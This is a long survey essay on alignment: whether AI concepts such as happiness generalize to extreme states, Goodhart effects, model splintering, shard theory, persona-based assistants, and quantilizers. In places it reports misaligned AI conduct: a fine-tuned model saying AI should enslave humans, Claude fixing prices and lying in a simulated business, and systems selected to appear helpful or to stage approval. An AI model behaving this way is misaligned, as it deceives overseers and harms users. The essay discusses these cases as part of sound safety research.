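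One reader suggested adding honesty and gave the example of ant traps. People who set these traps deceive ants into carrying poison home as food, but few would call those people dishonest. The reader argued that honesty applies to communication, and people don't regard ants as agents they communicate with. A superintelligent AI might regard humans in the same way. If honesty makes sense only between agents of roughly equal ability who have something to trade, then training an AI to be honest might not prevent it from deceiving people later.

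This is a good test because the two versions of the concept call for the same behavior in familiar states. Today's AI systems deal with people mostly through conversation, so an AI following "don't deceive people" would act the same as one following "don't deceive those you need to communicate with." The two rules call for different behavior only when the AI no longer needs people's cooperation. An increase in the AI's abilities would be enough to bring this about, even without selection for deception.

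Replies to the ant-trap comment compared an ambush in war with a false surrender. Both deceive the enemy, but the false surrender is much worse, because both sides benefit from a signal of surrender they can trust. This suggests that many minds might form a concept of honesty, because any group of agents that has to cooperate needs signals it can rely on. But an AI that had nothing to gain from such signals would have no need to protect them. Another reply noted that "dishonest" already implies disapproval, so people who agree on all the facts of an ambush may still disagree about whether it was dishonest.

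A second reader doubted that "chair" is natural at all. Stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. A mind without a body might never form this concept by observing furniture, but it could learn it from people's descriptions. Language models probably learn many human concepts this way. A commenter on *Alignment By Default* argued that even "human values" could be represented in an AI just by training it on text that contains the phrase. But people use the phrase in contradictory ways, and the commenter expected that an AI maximizing "human values" in the sense used in the average YouTube video would produce displays of virtue but improve little.

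### An AI that predicts better than people do

The theorem assumes that the person and the AI make the same predictions about the two parts. In a footnote to *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, Bostock (2026) objects that theorems like this one don't apply to a superintelligence, because it will have a stronger predictive model of the world than people have.

As a general rule, this seems too strong. Wentworth and Lorell require the agents to agree only about X₁ and X₂. An AI might understand the origin of the universe far better than we do and still predict the two regions of gas exactly as a physicist would. Scientific concepts have survived similar improvements in understanding. General relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity, but it gives nearly the same predictions for falling apples, and people still use Newton's concepts to describe their fall.

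The first of the two theorems in *Natural Latents* also doesn't involve agents. It needs only one probability distribution, which can be the AI's. Suppose that, according to the AI's superior predictions, a friend's letters alone would reveal the friend's happiness, as people understand it, and so would the friend's sleep alone. If the AI's variables fully explain the connection between the letters and the sleep, those variables determine the friend's happiness, even if people's predictions are much worse.

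Bostock's objection is stronger where better predictions show that a human concept was confused, as in Demski's example of depression. If no single condition underlies a patient's mood and sleep, the two are no longer evidence of the same thing, so redundancy fails under the AI's distribution and the theorem guarantees nothing. Human concepts of the mind seem more likely to be confused in this way than human concepts of gases.

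Bostock also doubts that there is a simple natural abstraction of the good. To Bostock, people who believe they have found one seem to leave out much of what others value. One example is a utilitarian who would fill the universe with shrimp on heroin. Even if Bostock is right, an AI might still be able to represent human values. Wentworth had already pointed out that "tree" is a natural concept even though trees are extremely complicated, because a short summary is enough for most purposes. But a summary that is good enough for prediction may be a bad target for optimization. An optimizer that maximizes the summary can set the omitted details to anything, and many of those details matter in human lives.

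According to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky expects AI systems' internal concepts to become more alien as the systems grow more powerful. He thinks translation between human and AI concepts might work for a while, but would fail once an AI optimized the world hard enough, and everyone would die. The exception would be an objective natural enough to survive translation. Yudkowsky and Wentworth therefore disagree mainly about which concepts are that natural. The theorem supports Wentworth's view for temperature but leaves the question open for happiness.

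### Whether separately trained models converge

Wentworth and Lorell give three kinds of evidence that different minds form similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things a word might mean. Researchers find many structures inside neural networks that people can recognize. Separately trained networks also seem to develop similar internal representations, as Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024).

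Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models by checking which pictures each model represented as most alike. Models that performed well on many tasks agreed with one another more than weaker models did. Better language models also grouped captions more like image models grouped the matching pictures. Their explanation was that a model with more tasks to perform has fewer suitable ways to represent the world. But the agreement between language and image models reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

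Networks can also behave similarly while representing information differently. Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a small trained adapter. If the combined network works well, many take this as a sign that the two networks represent similar information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu stitched together networks with very different biases, and even networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data. They could also replace a network's representations with clustered random noise. A successful stitch therefore shows that the later layers can use the adapted output of the early layers, but the early layers may still represent something quite different.

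Models that start out the same can diverge in unfamiliar cases. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen took BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random details of this training. Their accuracy on ordinary test sentences ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On cases such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

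These copies shared a world model, so differences in what they had learned from the large body of text can't explain the result. The last stage of training must have led them to use that shared knowledge differently, which the ordinary test didn't reveal. The sentences that exposed a shortcut were ordinary English rather than extreme states, since nobody had searched for the ones with the highest scores.

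Feather and colleagues' metamers, which other networks usually failed to recognize, are a similar warning about images. Most of the evidence for convergence comes from photographs, captions and other familiar material, so it supports step 1 of the argument, correspondence in familiar states. A better test for extreme states would optimize an input to score as high as possible on one model's concept, then check whether separately trained models and people still recognized it. The image experiments came close to this test. Adversarially trained networks did better in them, which suggests that how well a concept holds up under optimization may depend a lot on how the system learned it.

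### The hopeful case and its limits

*Alignment By Default* describes a hopeful case with two stages. First, a model trained only to predict the world develops a simple internal representation of human values, which Wentworth thought about 70% likely. Then training on human feedback leads the AI to use that representation, which he thought only 10–20% likely. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, and he put the overall chance at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

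The first stage would fail if a model contained all the information about human values but had no simple variable for them. A simulation of every molecule in a person would contain that person's values, but nobody could locate them in it. Wentworth expected real networks to avoid this because they are too small to track every molecule and have to summarize. Larger networks have less need to summarize, although no realistic system comes close to simulating people molecule by molecule.

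The second stage involves more optimization than it first appears to. Developers would try many training objectives and keep the systems that seemed to do what people wanted. Wentworth expected this to select for systems that appear to work, whether or not they do. He called this deception, though it need not be intentional.

Wentworth also doubted that alignment reached in this way would be "robust to scale", that is, would keep working as systems became more powerful. He planned to use one roughly human-level aligned AI to develop better methods for its successors. If that AI had a basically correct concept of human values and pursued it, errors should not grow from one generation to the next, though it could still make ordinary mistakes. If it had instead learned to look helpful, it would design a successor that was better at looking helpful. Wentworth admitted that people would have no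 sure way to tell which kind of AI they had.

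## When the human concept itself gives no clear verdict

Wentworth hoped that an AI would form a basically correct concept of human values, but a concept can be correct only about questions that have an answer. The comparison between A(s) and H(s) assumed that the human variable H has a value in every state. In some extreme states, people may be unable to say whether anyone is happy, or may give contradictory answers.

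### Bliss, copies and beings built to be pleased

Suppose someone freely chooses a harmless drug that will keep them in bliss for the rest of a long life. Unlike Soares's prisoners, they wanted this and still want it. But they never finish anything they start, and the death of a friend doesn't sadden them. Some people would call them the happiest person alive. Others would say that happiness has to respond to what happens in a person's life, so this person can no longer be happy or unhappy.

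People also disagree about Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its users any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Yudkowsky thinks a future without "contact with reality" would lose its value. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith mentions that various friends of his endorse such a future.

It is unclear how to count copied minds. We can judge a world by its total happiness, N × h, where N is the number of people and h is their average happiness, or by h alone. Both methods rank options identically when N stays the same, so people seldom have to choose between them. But suppose a computer could run a trillion copies of one fairly contented person (h = 0.5) in place of 10 billion varied people (h = 0.8). Total happiness would rise from 8 billion to 500 billion, while average happiness would fall.

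If engineers designed creatures who found sorting pebbles as delightful as people find falling in love, the creatures would be happy by almost any standard. People would still dispute whether it is good to make them, and whether they could ever replace us. The word "happy" clearly applies to these creatures, but it is unclear whether making them would achieve the goal "make people happy", because nobody who set that goal had to consider which people should exist.

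### Moral theories at the extremes

*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), a blog post by Scott Alexander, explains how people can share a word for years without noticing that they mean different things by it. The title refers to a statistical fact. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip.

Alexander thinks "happiness", like "strength", is one word for several things that usually go together. Scandinavian countries rank happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and Latin American countries rank happiest when they ask about positive emotions. Australia does well on avoiding depression, and African countries rank highest for how meaningful people find their lives.

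A child might learn the word "happy" from a millionaire with a loving family, whom everyone calls happy, and a prisoner in chronic pain, whom everyone calls unhappy. These examples don't show whether happiness means satisfaction with life or pleasant feelings. So one adult may think Finns are happier than Costa Ricans, and another may think the opposite, though both agree that Costa Ricans are happier than North Koreans. Alexander suggests that two people could agree on 99.9% of such questions and never discover that their concepts differ. This is the second step of the argument, applied to two people.

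He thinks the same is true of morality. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all agree that one should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But if they took their theories to the limit, he writes, utilitarians should fill the universe with rats on heroin, while believers should spend eternity singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations can take any of them. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

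Alexander finds the same division in himself. His morality is something like "follow all the lines", so when they separate, every destination seems awful to him. He says utilitarianism works well while creating and destroying people is hard, but once it becomes easy, one version implies that there should be ever more people and another that there should be none. He concludes that finding a morality for such a world may be impossible, at least for someone who thinks, as he does, that ethics depends on what people mean by it.

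One reader objected that someone with no real moral system should feel indifferent to these outcomes, not disgusted. Another replied that disgust can be an immediate reaction, which a person may overrule after thinking about it. Someone may therefore be disgusted by both futures and still have no considered judgment about which is better.

### Features that stop occurring together

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this process *model splintering*. In *Reward splintering for AI design* (2021), he treats most descriptive words as labels for bundles of features that normally occur together. A concept splinters when the features separate and the label no longer fits well. Happy people today usually smile, say that they are happy, remember yesterday and have biological bodies. Someone with paralyzed face muscles can be happy without smiling. It is less clear whether a person who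 can't form new memories, or a simple program that prints "I am happy" forever, is truly happy. Armstrong considers both cases judgment calls, but he is inclined to count the person as happy and not the program.

Decisions about unclear cases matter more when the concept is a goal. A psychologist who decides that people who can't form new memories lack "true happiness" has only changed how those people are classified. If an AI that maximizes happiness adopts the same definition, it can sacrifice their happiness to other aims.

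Armstrong illustrates the process with an AI that talks to people, who then click a button to report whether they were happy with the conversation. The AI is rewarded when they click "happy". Later it notices that smiles almost perfectly match the clicks. Two goals now fit its training, but they lead to the same behavior unless, for example, smiling people leave without clicking and bored people click at random.

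A capable AI can also separate features by its own actions. In training, an AI that enforces the law takes the law as given. If it later becomes powerful enough to change the law, it could switch to one that everybody already obeys. Armstrong's *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* (2021) similarly describes definitions of happy humans as decent cuts through the space of actual things but "terrible cuts in the space of potential things", so they become less useful as an AI can make more of those potential things real.

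An AI can also reconnect features that have separated. For example, an AI whose two goals are happiness and law enforcement might notice that its programmers approve of both, and use their approval to settle conflicts between the goals. But an AI could obtain approval by staging what people see.

Armstrong's slides on "generalised" models give the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. While Yugoslavia existed, such a person could be committed to all three causes and never have to rank them. When the country broke up, they had to choose. Armstrong calls these "strong underdefined preferences". They are strong because the person would have made real sacrifices for each cause, and underdefined because nothing in the person's past settled which came first.

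### When the extremes stay linked

The statistics alone would support a milder conclusion than Alexander's. Suppose two normally distributed traits have a correlation of 0.9. About 54% of the people in the top 1% for one trait are also in the top 1% for the other. At the one-in-a-million level, the overlap is only about 26%, and it falls toward zero at greater extremes. But people who are one in a million on the first trait still average more than 4 standard deviations above the mean on the second. Alexander acknowledges that moral theories diverge far more than this. A religious believer, for example, would see a universe of blissful nervous tissue as an abomination rather than the second-best outcome.

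Two traits can also stay linked at the extremes. If they share a cause that occasionally takes enormous values, while everything else that affects them varies modestly, then an extreme value of one almost always comes with an extreme value of the other. They can also stay linked if each promotes the other. For example, sleeping well makes someone better company, which improves their friendships, and good friendships help them sleep. If the parts of happiness support each other like this, very happy lives could have all of them. An optimizer that raises the score through these ordinary causes would tend to keep the parts together, but one that acts directly on a single part, as a drug does, would not.

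Some evidence suggests that character traits in language models are linked. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. Afterwards it also gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. Sandipan Kundu and colleagues (2023) found that training a model on a single principle, to do what is best for humanity, made it about as harmless as training it on a long list of specific rules. So a model may learn "good" as a single bundle of traits, although the first experiment shows that the whole bundle can also turn bad. Neither experiment tested extreme states. A direct test would measure whether a model's honesty holds up, falls to an ordinary level or reverses as developers optimize harder for helpfulness.

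### Whether the argument condemns people too

The usual argument that a slightly wrong goal is ruinous relies on extremal Goodhart. Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to people as well as AI. People's values also differ slightly, so anyone who rearranged the galaxies according to their own values might produce a future that is worthless to everyone else. Classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, read the same blogs and think alike. But he says the first group's values, optimized without limit, lead to a universe of bliss and the second group's to an empty one. Even the classical utilitarians might split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure.

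Carlsmith finds the same difficulty in a common explanation of how AI would go wrong. Soares expects the first powerful AIs to be tangles of conflicting drives, whose final goals depend on how they resolve the conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects false beliefs but not goals. Carlsmith observes that both points are also true of people. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that nobody should trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self, because reading a book or falling in love could change their goals.

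Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create futures far better than one full of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless AI goal. Anyone who agrees, he argues, has to say which premise fails for people and then ask whether it also fails for AI.

One reply is that people would agree if they thought for long enough. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay where the comment *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* appears, one participant quotes Yudkowsky's argument that even psychopaths share a moral framework with the rest of us if, fully informed, they would choose to take a pill that cured them. Carlsmith calls such convergence a "thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Another participant expects that a psychopath's ideal world would not be full of paperclips, but might well have no place for people like the participant.

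A better reply is that people's values refer to each other. If part of what you want is for me to get what I want, your perfect future has to include something I value, even if our tastes differ. The commenter who proposed this thought it plausible, but not certain, that a well-chosen person would keep caring about others in this way after long reflection. The outcome would also depend entirely on the powerful person's concept of what others want, which could have errors of its own.

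People may also need only a share of the future. One commenter imagined a world where everyone wants plenty of tasty food and nobody cares whether others starve. Their goals have nothing in common, yet they could all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone, because each person's appetite has a limit. Carlsmith had considered that people's selfish wants might "saturate", and asked whether an AI's values could be made to do the same.

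A more limited reply is that giving the right things the wrong weights can do far less damage than leaving one out, as the models by Cross and colleagues and by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested. The difference between two people who value both pleasure and contact with reality, but weigh them differently, may therefore do less damage than the difference between Yudkowsky and someone who gives contact with reality no weight.

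Other readers accepted the conclusion. One wrote that handing part of the future to an average person's idealized values would be about as worthless as handing it to a paperclip maximizer. Another distrusted even themselves, saying that power corrupts and that they could think well about ethics only among equals.

Another reader thought any argument that made ordinary population growth look harmful must be faulty, since every new person has somewhat different values. But most people's ordinary concerns overlap; as one commenter put it, almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Carlsmith's worry applies to somebody with the power to remake everything. He notes that people have never had identical values and live together partly through checks and balances, which involve "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what each would do with unlimited power. He warns that this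 offers limited comfort, because AI may upset the balance, and a world divided among many powerful AIs with worthless goals would not be much better than one ruled by a single such AI.

### Conflicts and gaps

These disputes make it necessary to separate two cases that the argument about extreme states can conflate. Let H₁, H₂ and so on be the extensions of a human concept that people would consider reasonable, all of which agree in familiar states. If the AI variable A scores a state high and every extension scores it low, there is a *conflict* with a settled human verdict. If some extensions score the state high and others score it low, there is a *gap*, and A fills it.

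A galaxy of molecular smiley faces is a conflict, while the voluntary user of the bliss drug falls in a gap. The border between conflicts and gaps is vague because people can disagree about which extensions of a concept are reasonable. Armstrong's program that prints "I am happy" is near that border, since most people would probably refuse to call the program happy but a few might hesitate.

Step 4, in which the optimizer favors states that score high and are bad for people, holds for conflicts. In a gap, the AI has made no mistake that better training data could correct, because examples from familiar states fit H₁ and H₂ equally well. Its variable will still produce a number, much as a classifier with no "none of these" option must output a label. The harm is that the AI may decide a question for everyone, perhaps permanently, when people have not decided it themselves.

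Sometimes a human concept gives no clear verdict because nobody has a firm view, and sometimes because people hold firm views that disagree, as Yudkowsky and Carlsmith's friends may about experience machines. An AI that settles a question people disagree about in this way takes a side, and to people on the other side, its verdict will seem to conflict with their concept.

If an AI shows people the smiley faces and asks whether these are happy humans, the answer will expose the conflict. But when the human concept gives no clear verdict, the answer may depend on how the AI phrases the question. Armstrong notes that an AI able to predict which question will get which answer comes close to choosing its own goal and having people approve it.

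*I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* takes a more radical view, that nobody has a set of true values to be discovered. Working out what a person values always involves choices, such as what to do when they say different things at different times. If so, H depends on such choices even in familiar states, where the reasonable ones mostly lead to the same answer. But even when H gives no clear verdict, not every answer is acceptable. People who can't agree on whether the drug user is happy can still agree that a statue of a smiling person is not.

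## Whether a capable AI must seek extreme states

An AI's strange judgment about an extreme state does no harm if the AI never brings that state about. Step 3 of the argument is that the AI will bring it about, because strong optimization moves the world into extreme states. Most of the examples so far have assumed a system that compares many options and picks the highest-scoring one. Researchers disagree about whether a capable AI would have to work this way.

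### Caring about a score and caring about a thing

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a capable AI need not seek extreme states, and that much of the danger comes from a common design in which an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" scores them. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the actor's only goal is a high score, confusing the grader can serve that goal as well as producing diamonds. The actor therefore has a reason to search for the grader's mistakes, much as the process of evolving images found AlexNet's.

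The actor can look for plans that the grader overrates without tampering with anything. The grader could even be imaginary, such as Albert Einstein rating a plan after thinking about it for a while. Dewey's design, in which an AI judges every future by its current function, doesn't solve this problem, because the current function can also overrate plans. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would fail to train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence.

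Turner illustrates his alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. Either way, he studies at first. But the boy who cares about her judgment learns to predict it, and notices that she rates plans slightly higher if they involve the gym teacher she has a crush on. Once he is far cleverer, he discovers that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard while tilting his head would earn a rating of 10 million, where good behavior earns 8 or 9. The boy who cares about working hard may become just as clever, but he has no reason to look for the scribbles, because drawing them isn't hard work.

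A person still has to judge plans somehow, so Turner distinguishes using a score from pursuing one. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a score. A commenter suggested telling the two apart by asking whether the person would want to receive and carry out the highest-rated of all possible plans. Most people wouldn't, since the plan that sounds more fun than any other might only sound fun.

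In Turner's account, to value something is to have many small habits of thought that push decisions toward it in particular situations. For example, someone who values candy reaches for it when they see it and plans a trip to the store when they are hungry. A person who lost one of these habits would still value candy, and the habits do not add up to a single number that the person tries to maximize. In the terms of the five steps, such a mind would have an AI variable that influences its choices, but it would not search for the state where that variable is highest.

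Turner adds that an agent that can think about its own thinking would avoid ideas likely to fool it. An AI that valued diamonds would predict that imagining a manipulative superintelligence in detail might mislead it and wouldn't produce diamonds, so it would think about something else. Such an agent could still make mistakes. One reader imagined the hard-working boy reading about neuroscience, asking a friend to operate on his brain to cure his distractions, and dying. Turner agreed that this could happen, but thought such errors would be much rarer in an agent that wasn't looking for them.

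### Whose mistakes the agent avoids

This objection is strong against a system that pursues the output of a grader. As one critic pointed out, it is weaker against a system whose own concept differs from ours. The critic and the AI both want diamonds, but their concepts of a diamond differ. If the AI finds something that fits its concept but not the critic's, the critic will call this exploiting a loophole, but to the AI it is a clever way to make diamonds. The AI's wish not to fool itself does not prevent this, because by its own standards it hasn't been fooled.

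Another critic described how an AI could reach the edge of its concept just by trying to save energy. Suppose it runs an enormous fleet of diamond factories and thinks of a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. At that scale, even a saving of 0.001% is large, so the AI works out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. It now has a reason to make whatever stones take the least energy and still fit its concept, even though it has no wish to deceive anyone, and a human jeweler might draw the line elsewhere. The care-home AI would have the same reason to work out how sedated a resident can be and still count as happy.

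Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. Two students will both do well at school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other slightly more about learning. Similarly, someone fanatical about pink diamonds and someone fanatical about white ones would both make diamonds, however intelligent they became. The critic agreed that losing one habit would do little harm, but worried about errors that change what the AI pursues, because a capable AI would pursue the wrong thing just as effectively. If trainers mistake a picture of a diamond for a diamond and reward the AI for it, the AI may come to value pictures. If they reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", it may later fill the universe with quartz.

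Soares's *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* assumes that developers would want an early powerful AI to perform a "pivotal act", a drastic step that ends the immediate danger from AI and that people couldn't take themselves. An AI that can do this can also reach extreme states that its makers can't, so they can't check its concept there beforehand. The same problem arises with less drastic uses, since people would want a very capable AI mainly for things they can't do. But an AI that can reach extreme states need not prefer them. It could use new technology to cure a disease and leave people's lives otherwise much as they were.

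Soares's point about conflicting drives also applies to a mind made of many small habits. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, he observed that most people care about others too much to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, yet people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who reflects on this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or less about nearby ones. An AI with separate drives toward diamonds, glittering things and efficient use of memory would face many such conflicts.

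Turner answered that an AI choosing mainly by how many diamonds result would refuse to adopt any goal that led to fewer of them. That seems right if, as Turner specified, the drive toward diamonds is strong when the AI settles its conflicts. Turner also accepted that a wide range of such minds would eventually maximize some consistent measure of value. The objection is therefore less reassuring about a mature AI than about a young one. If the mature AI's measure differs from human values, step 3 may apply to it.

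### Selection without a maximizer

A selection process may favor the AI that gets the highest score even if no AI seeks that score. Reinforcement learning does this during training, whatever the model's goals are. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, language models shifted toward answers that the reward models overrated, and this did not require the language models to have a high score as a goal. Turner's objection is about how a finished agent makes decisions, so it does not address this kind of selection.

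Running many copies can have a similar effect. Suppose again that one state in a million scores extremely high and is terrible, and that 10,000 copies of an AI each consider 100 plans at random. Each copy has only a 0.01% chance of finding an odd plan. If every copy carries out its own best plan, there is a 63% chance that at least one copy carries out an odd one. If the company instead has every copy use the highest-scoring of the 10,000 proposals, it is in effect comparing a million plans, and there is a 63% chance that all the copies carry out an odd one.

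Competition between companies could combine their separate searches into a larger one without anyone planning it. If firms copy whichever rival's AI earns the most, the systems in use after several rounds will have been selected by a much larger search than any one firm carried out. This process is slower and easier to interrupt than a single agent's search, because each round may change the systems only slightly and people have time to object between rounds.

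Competition might also favor agents that maximize. A commenter suggested to Turner that an AI that always took the highest-scoring plan would beat one that didn't, given equal resources. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that considers every plan must spend effort protecting its judgment from the most misleading ones, while an agent that never considers those plans saves that effort. This is plausible for plans that would fool the agent itself. But it doesn't follow that avoiding states people would hate also saves effort, and an AI that didn't avoid them might well have an advantage.

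### Assistants as learned characters

Current AI assistants are neither pure maximizers nor people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describe how such assistants form in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In their account, a language model first learns to predict text. To predict the next line of a novel well, it has to keep track of what the characters believe and want, so it learns to simulate many kinds of character. Later training on conversations between a user and an "Assistant" mainly selects and refines one of them.

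This account predicts that rewarding a response will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. That would explain why Betley and colleagues' model, after learning to write insecure code, also said that AI should enslave humans, since someone who hides security flaws in other people's software is probably malicious in other ways. The broader malice did not appear when researchers used the same code but had the prompts ask for insecure code, which fits the account because an obedient assistant would write such code on request.

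Marks and colleagues describe a study of models that turned malicious after narrow training. Researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled the malice, and the same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Training seems to have strengthened a character the model had already learned.

If this account is right, it weakens step 3 for current systems. Characters in human writing usually want many things and stop when they have enough, so an assistant modeled on them should behave more like the hard-working boy than the one who seeks ratings. Instructions can still push it toward a single goal. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximize profits in a simulated business, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. This is bad behavior, but it is not an extreme state, because businesspeople have done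 both for centuries.

The researchers are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the character explains. At one extreme, the underlying model is like a neutral computer that runs the character, and all the goal-seeking belongs to the character. At the other, the model is an alien agent that plays the character for its own purposes. Between these is what they call the router view, in which training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. For example, if developers trained an assistant to keep users engaged, the mechanism might switch to whichever character kept each user talking. The system would then be searching for ways to keep people talking, even though none of the characters had that goal. The researchers expect such a mechanism to be crude and its "goal" to be predictable from the training.

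One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect more than its own replies. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's unfinished message about a coin toss. Heads meant the Assistant would get a probability puzzle, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its Assistant training, the same model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances across 50 versions of the test. The researchers did not think such results settled which view was right.

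The researchers also note that networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from scratch, with no human characters to draw on. As developers increase the training that comes after text prediction, assistants may acquire more goal-seeking that does not come from human characters. Such training grew substantially during 2025, and the researchers did not find that their account became less accurate, but they thought it might in future.

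### Growing a character into a superintelligence

In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, Bostock accepts the persona account for the sake of argument but still expects it to fail as a safety plan. The text a language model learns from contains no real superintelligence, so further training would have to extrapolate what a superintelligent Claude would do. That Claude would face some questions involving concepts that no human has. Bostock illustrates this with nonsense words, asking what today's virtuous Claude would think about "plorking humanity's greenge".

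People who became superintelligent in a way they endorsed would also have to extend their values to new concepts. But they would do so by learning, reflecting and revising their goals, while the AI would do so mostly by solving enormous numbers of problems with checkable answers. Bostock writes that nobody would choose to grow up by doing programming and math while receiving heroin and electric shocks. Bostock doesn't claim to know how human values form, only that the two processes differ. Because they differ, the AI would probably not end up with the values that people would reach.

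One commenter objected that a model would never reach a point where it noticed it had become superintelligent and had to guess how a superintelligence behaves. The commenter said the motives that developers had strengthened throughout training "are mostly going to persist". An AI that had only pretended to be virtuous might stop pretending once it had power, but it would have been misaligned all along. Another commenter argued that current models seem to treat short-term rewards as largely separate from long-term aims, so extensive training on code need not change a model's vision of the future.

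An AI whose concern for happiness persisted as it grew more capable would not become indifferent to people, which would answer part of Bostock's worry. But it would still have to apply its concept of happiness to new cases, and even with the same motive it could reach a different verdict from the one people would reach after long reflection. The arrow analogy assumes that nothing guides both shots to the same place, but natural abstractions might.

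A third commenter pointed out that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no kind superintelligence to imitate either. The comparison therefore depends on the method of enhancement. Selecting embryos seems fairly safe but can raise intelligence only by a limited amount, while altering adult brains might distort values much as training does. Someone else proposed, much as Wentworth had, leaving the harder problem to AIs of roughly human ability that act as safety researchers, since the training text does contain characters like that. These AIs would stay closer to familiar cases, but they would eventually have to solve the problem that Bostock describes.

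### A very wide search with a reliable check

AI agents can already search on a scale that makes the question practical. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026 that 10,000 autonomous agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This resolved a problem that had been open for roughly 90 years. The agents took about 88 hours. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of text. That is about 13 million tokens per agent, roughly the length of 100 novels.

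OpenAI could let the agents search so widely because bad proofs are easy to reject. Checking the proof in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, took another 17 hours, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can repeat the check. If the agents had produced a million persuasive but mistaken proofs, Lean would have rejected them all, so more searching could only help.

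If the same 10,000 agents looked for the best way to make a city happy, nothing could check their answers the way Lean checks proofs. People could read the proposals, or a reward model could score them, but a wider search would also be more likely to find a proposal that misled the people or the model. The city could try a plan and see what happened, which works well for a new park but badly for anything irreversible.

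Even a reliable check covers only the question as written. The Navier–Stokes proof relies on a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, which the official problem allows. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the proof as eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". Lean could confirm that the proof established its stated theorem, but not that this was the theorem mathematicians most wanted.

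## Quantilization, or choosing at random among the better options

Where no check like Lean's exists, designers can still limit how strongly a search selects. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) gives a precise way to do this. A *quantilizer* draws options from some trusted source of behavior and picks at random from the better ones instead of taking the best. This limits how much more often it can do anything, good or bad, than the trusted source would.

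### The procedure

The trusted source is the *base distribution*, the spread of actions that counts as ordinary and safe. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. The designer also chooses a fraction q. The quantilizer then works as follows:

1. Take the base distribution, which gives every option a probability.
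2. Rank the options by their expected score.
3. Starting from the top, keep options until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last one would overshoot, count only part of its probability.
4. Draw one of the kept options at random, in proportion to the probability that counted.

Suppose the care-home AI uses a base distribution modeled on real managers, with q at 10% and these invented figures:

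| Plan | Base probability | Score | Chance with q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedate every resident | 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| Hire a music teacher | 3.99% | 0.90 | 39.9% |
| Hire two more nurses | 10% | 0.80 | 60% |
| Repaint the dining room | 30% | 0.60 | 0% |
| Change nothing | 56% | 0.50 | 0% |

A maximizer would sedate the residents every time, while the quantilizer does so one time in a thousand and still averages 0.84, well above the base distribution's 0.58. If q were 100%, the quantilizer would behave exactly like the managers. As q shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to things a manager might conceivably do.

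### A limit on every cost

Let p(x) be the base probability of an option x and Q(x) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Options outside the top fraction have Q(x) = 0. Options inside it have Q(x) = p(x)/q, except that the one on the boundary may have less. So for every option,

Q(x) ≤ p(x)/q.

Now let c(x) be any cost that is never negative, such as the harm that a plan does and the score ignores. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all options gives

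Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(x) c(x).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's. The factor is 10 for q = 10% and 100 for q = 1%. In the care home, the quantilizer sedates residents ten times as often as the managers would, the most the limit allows.

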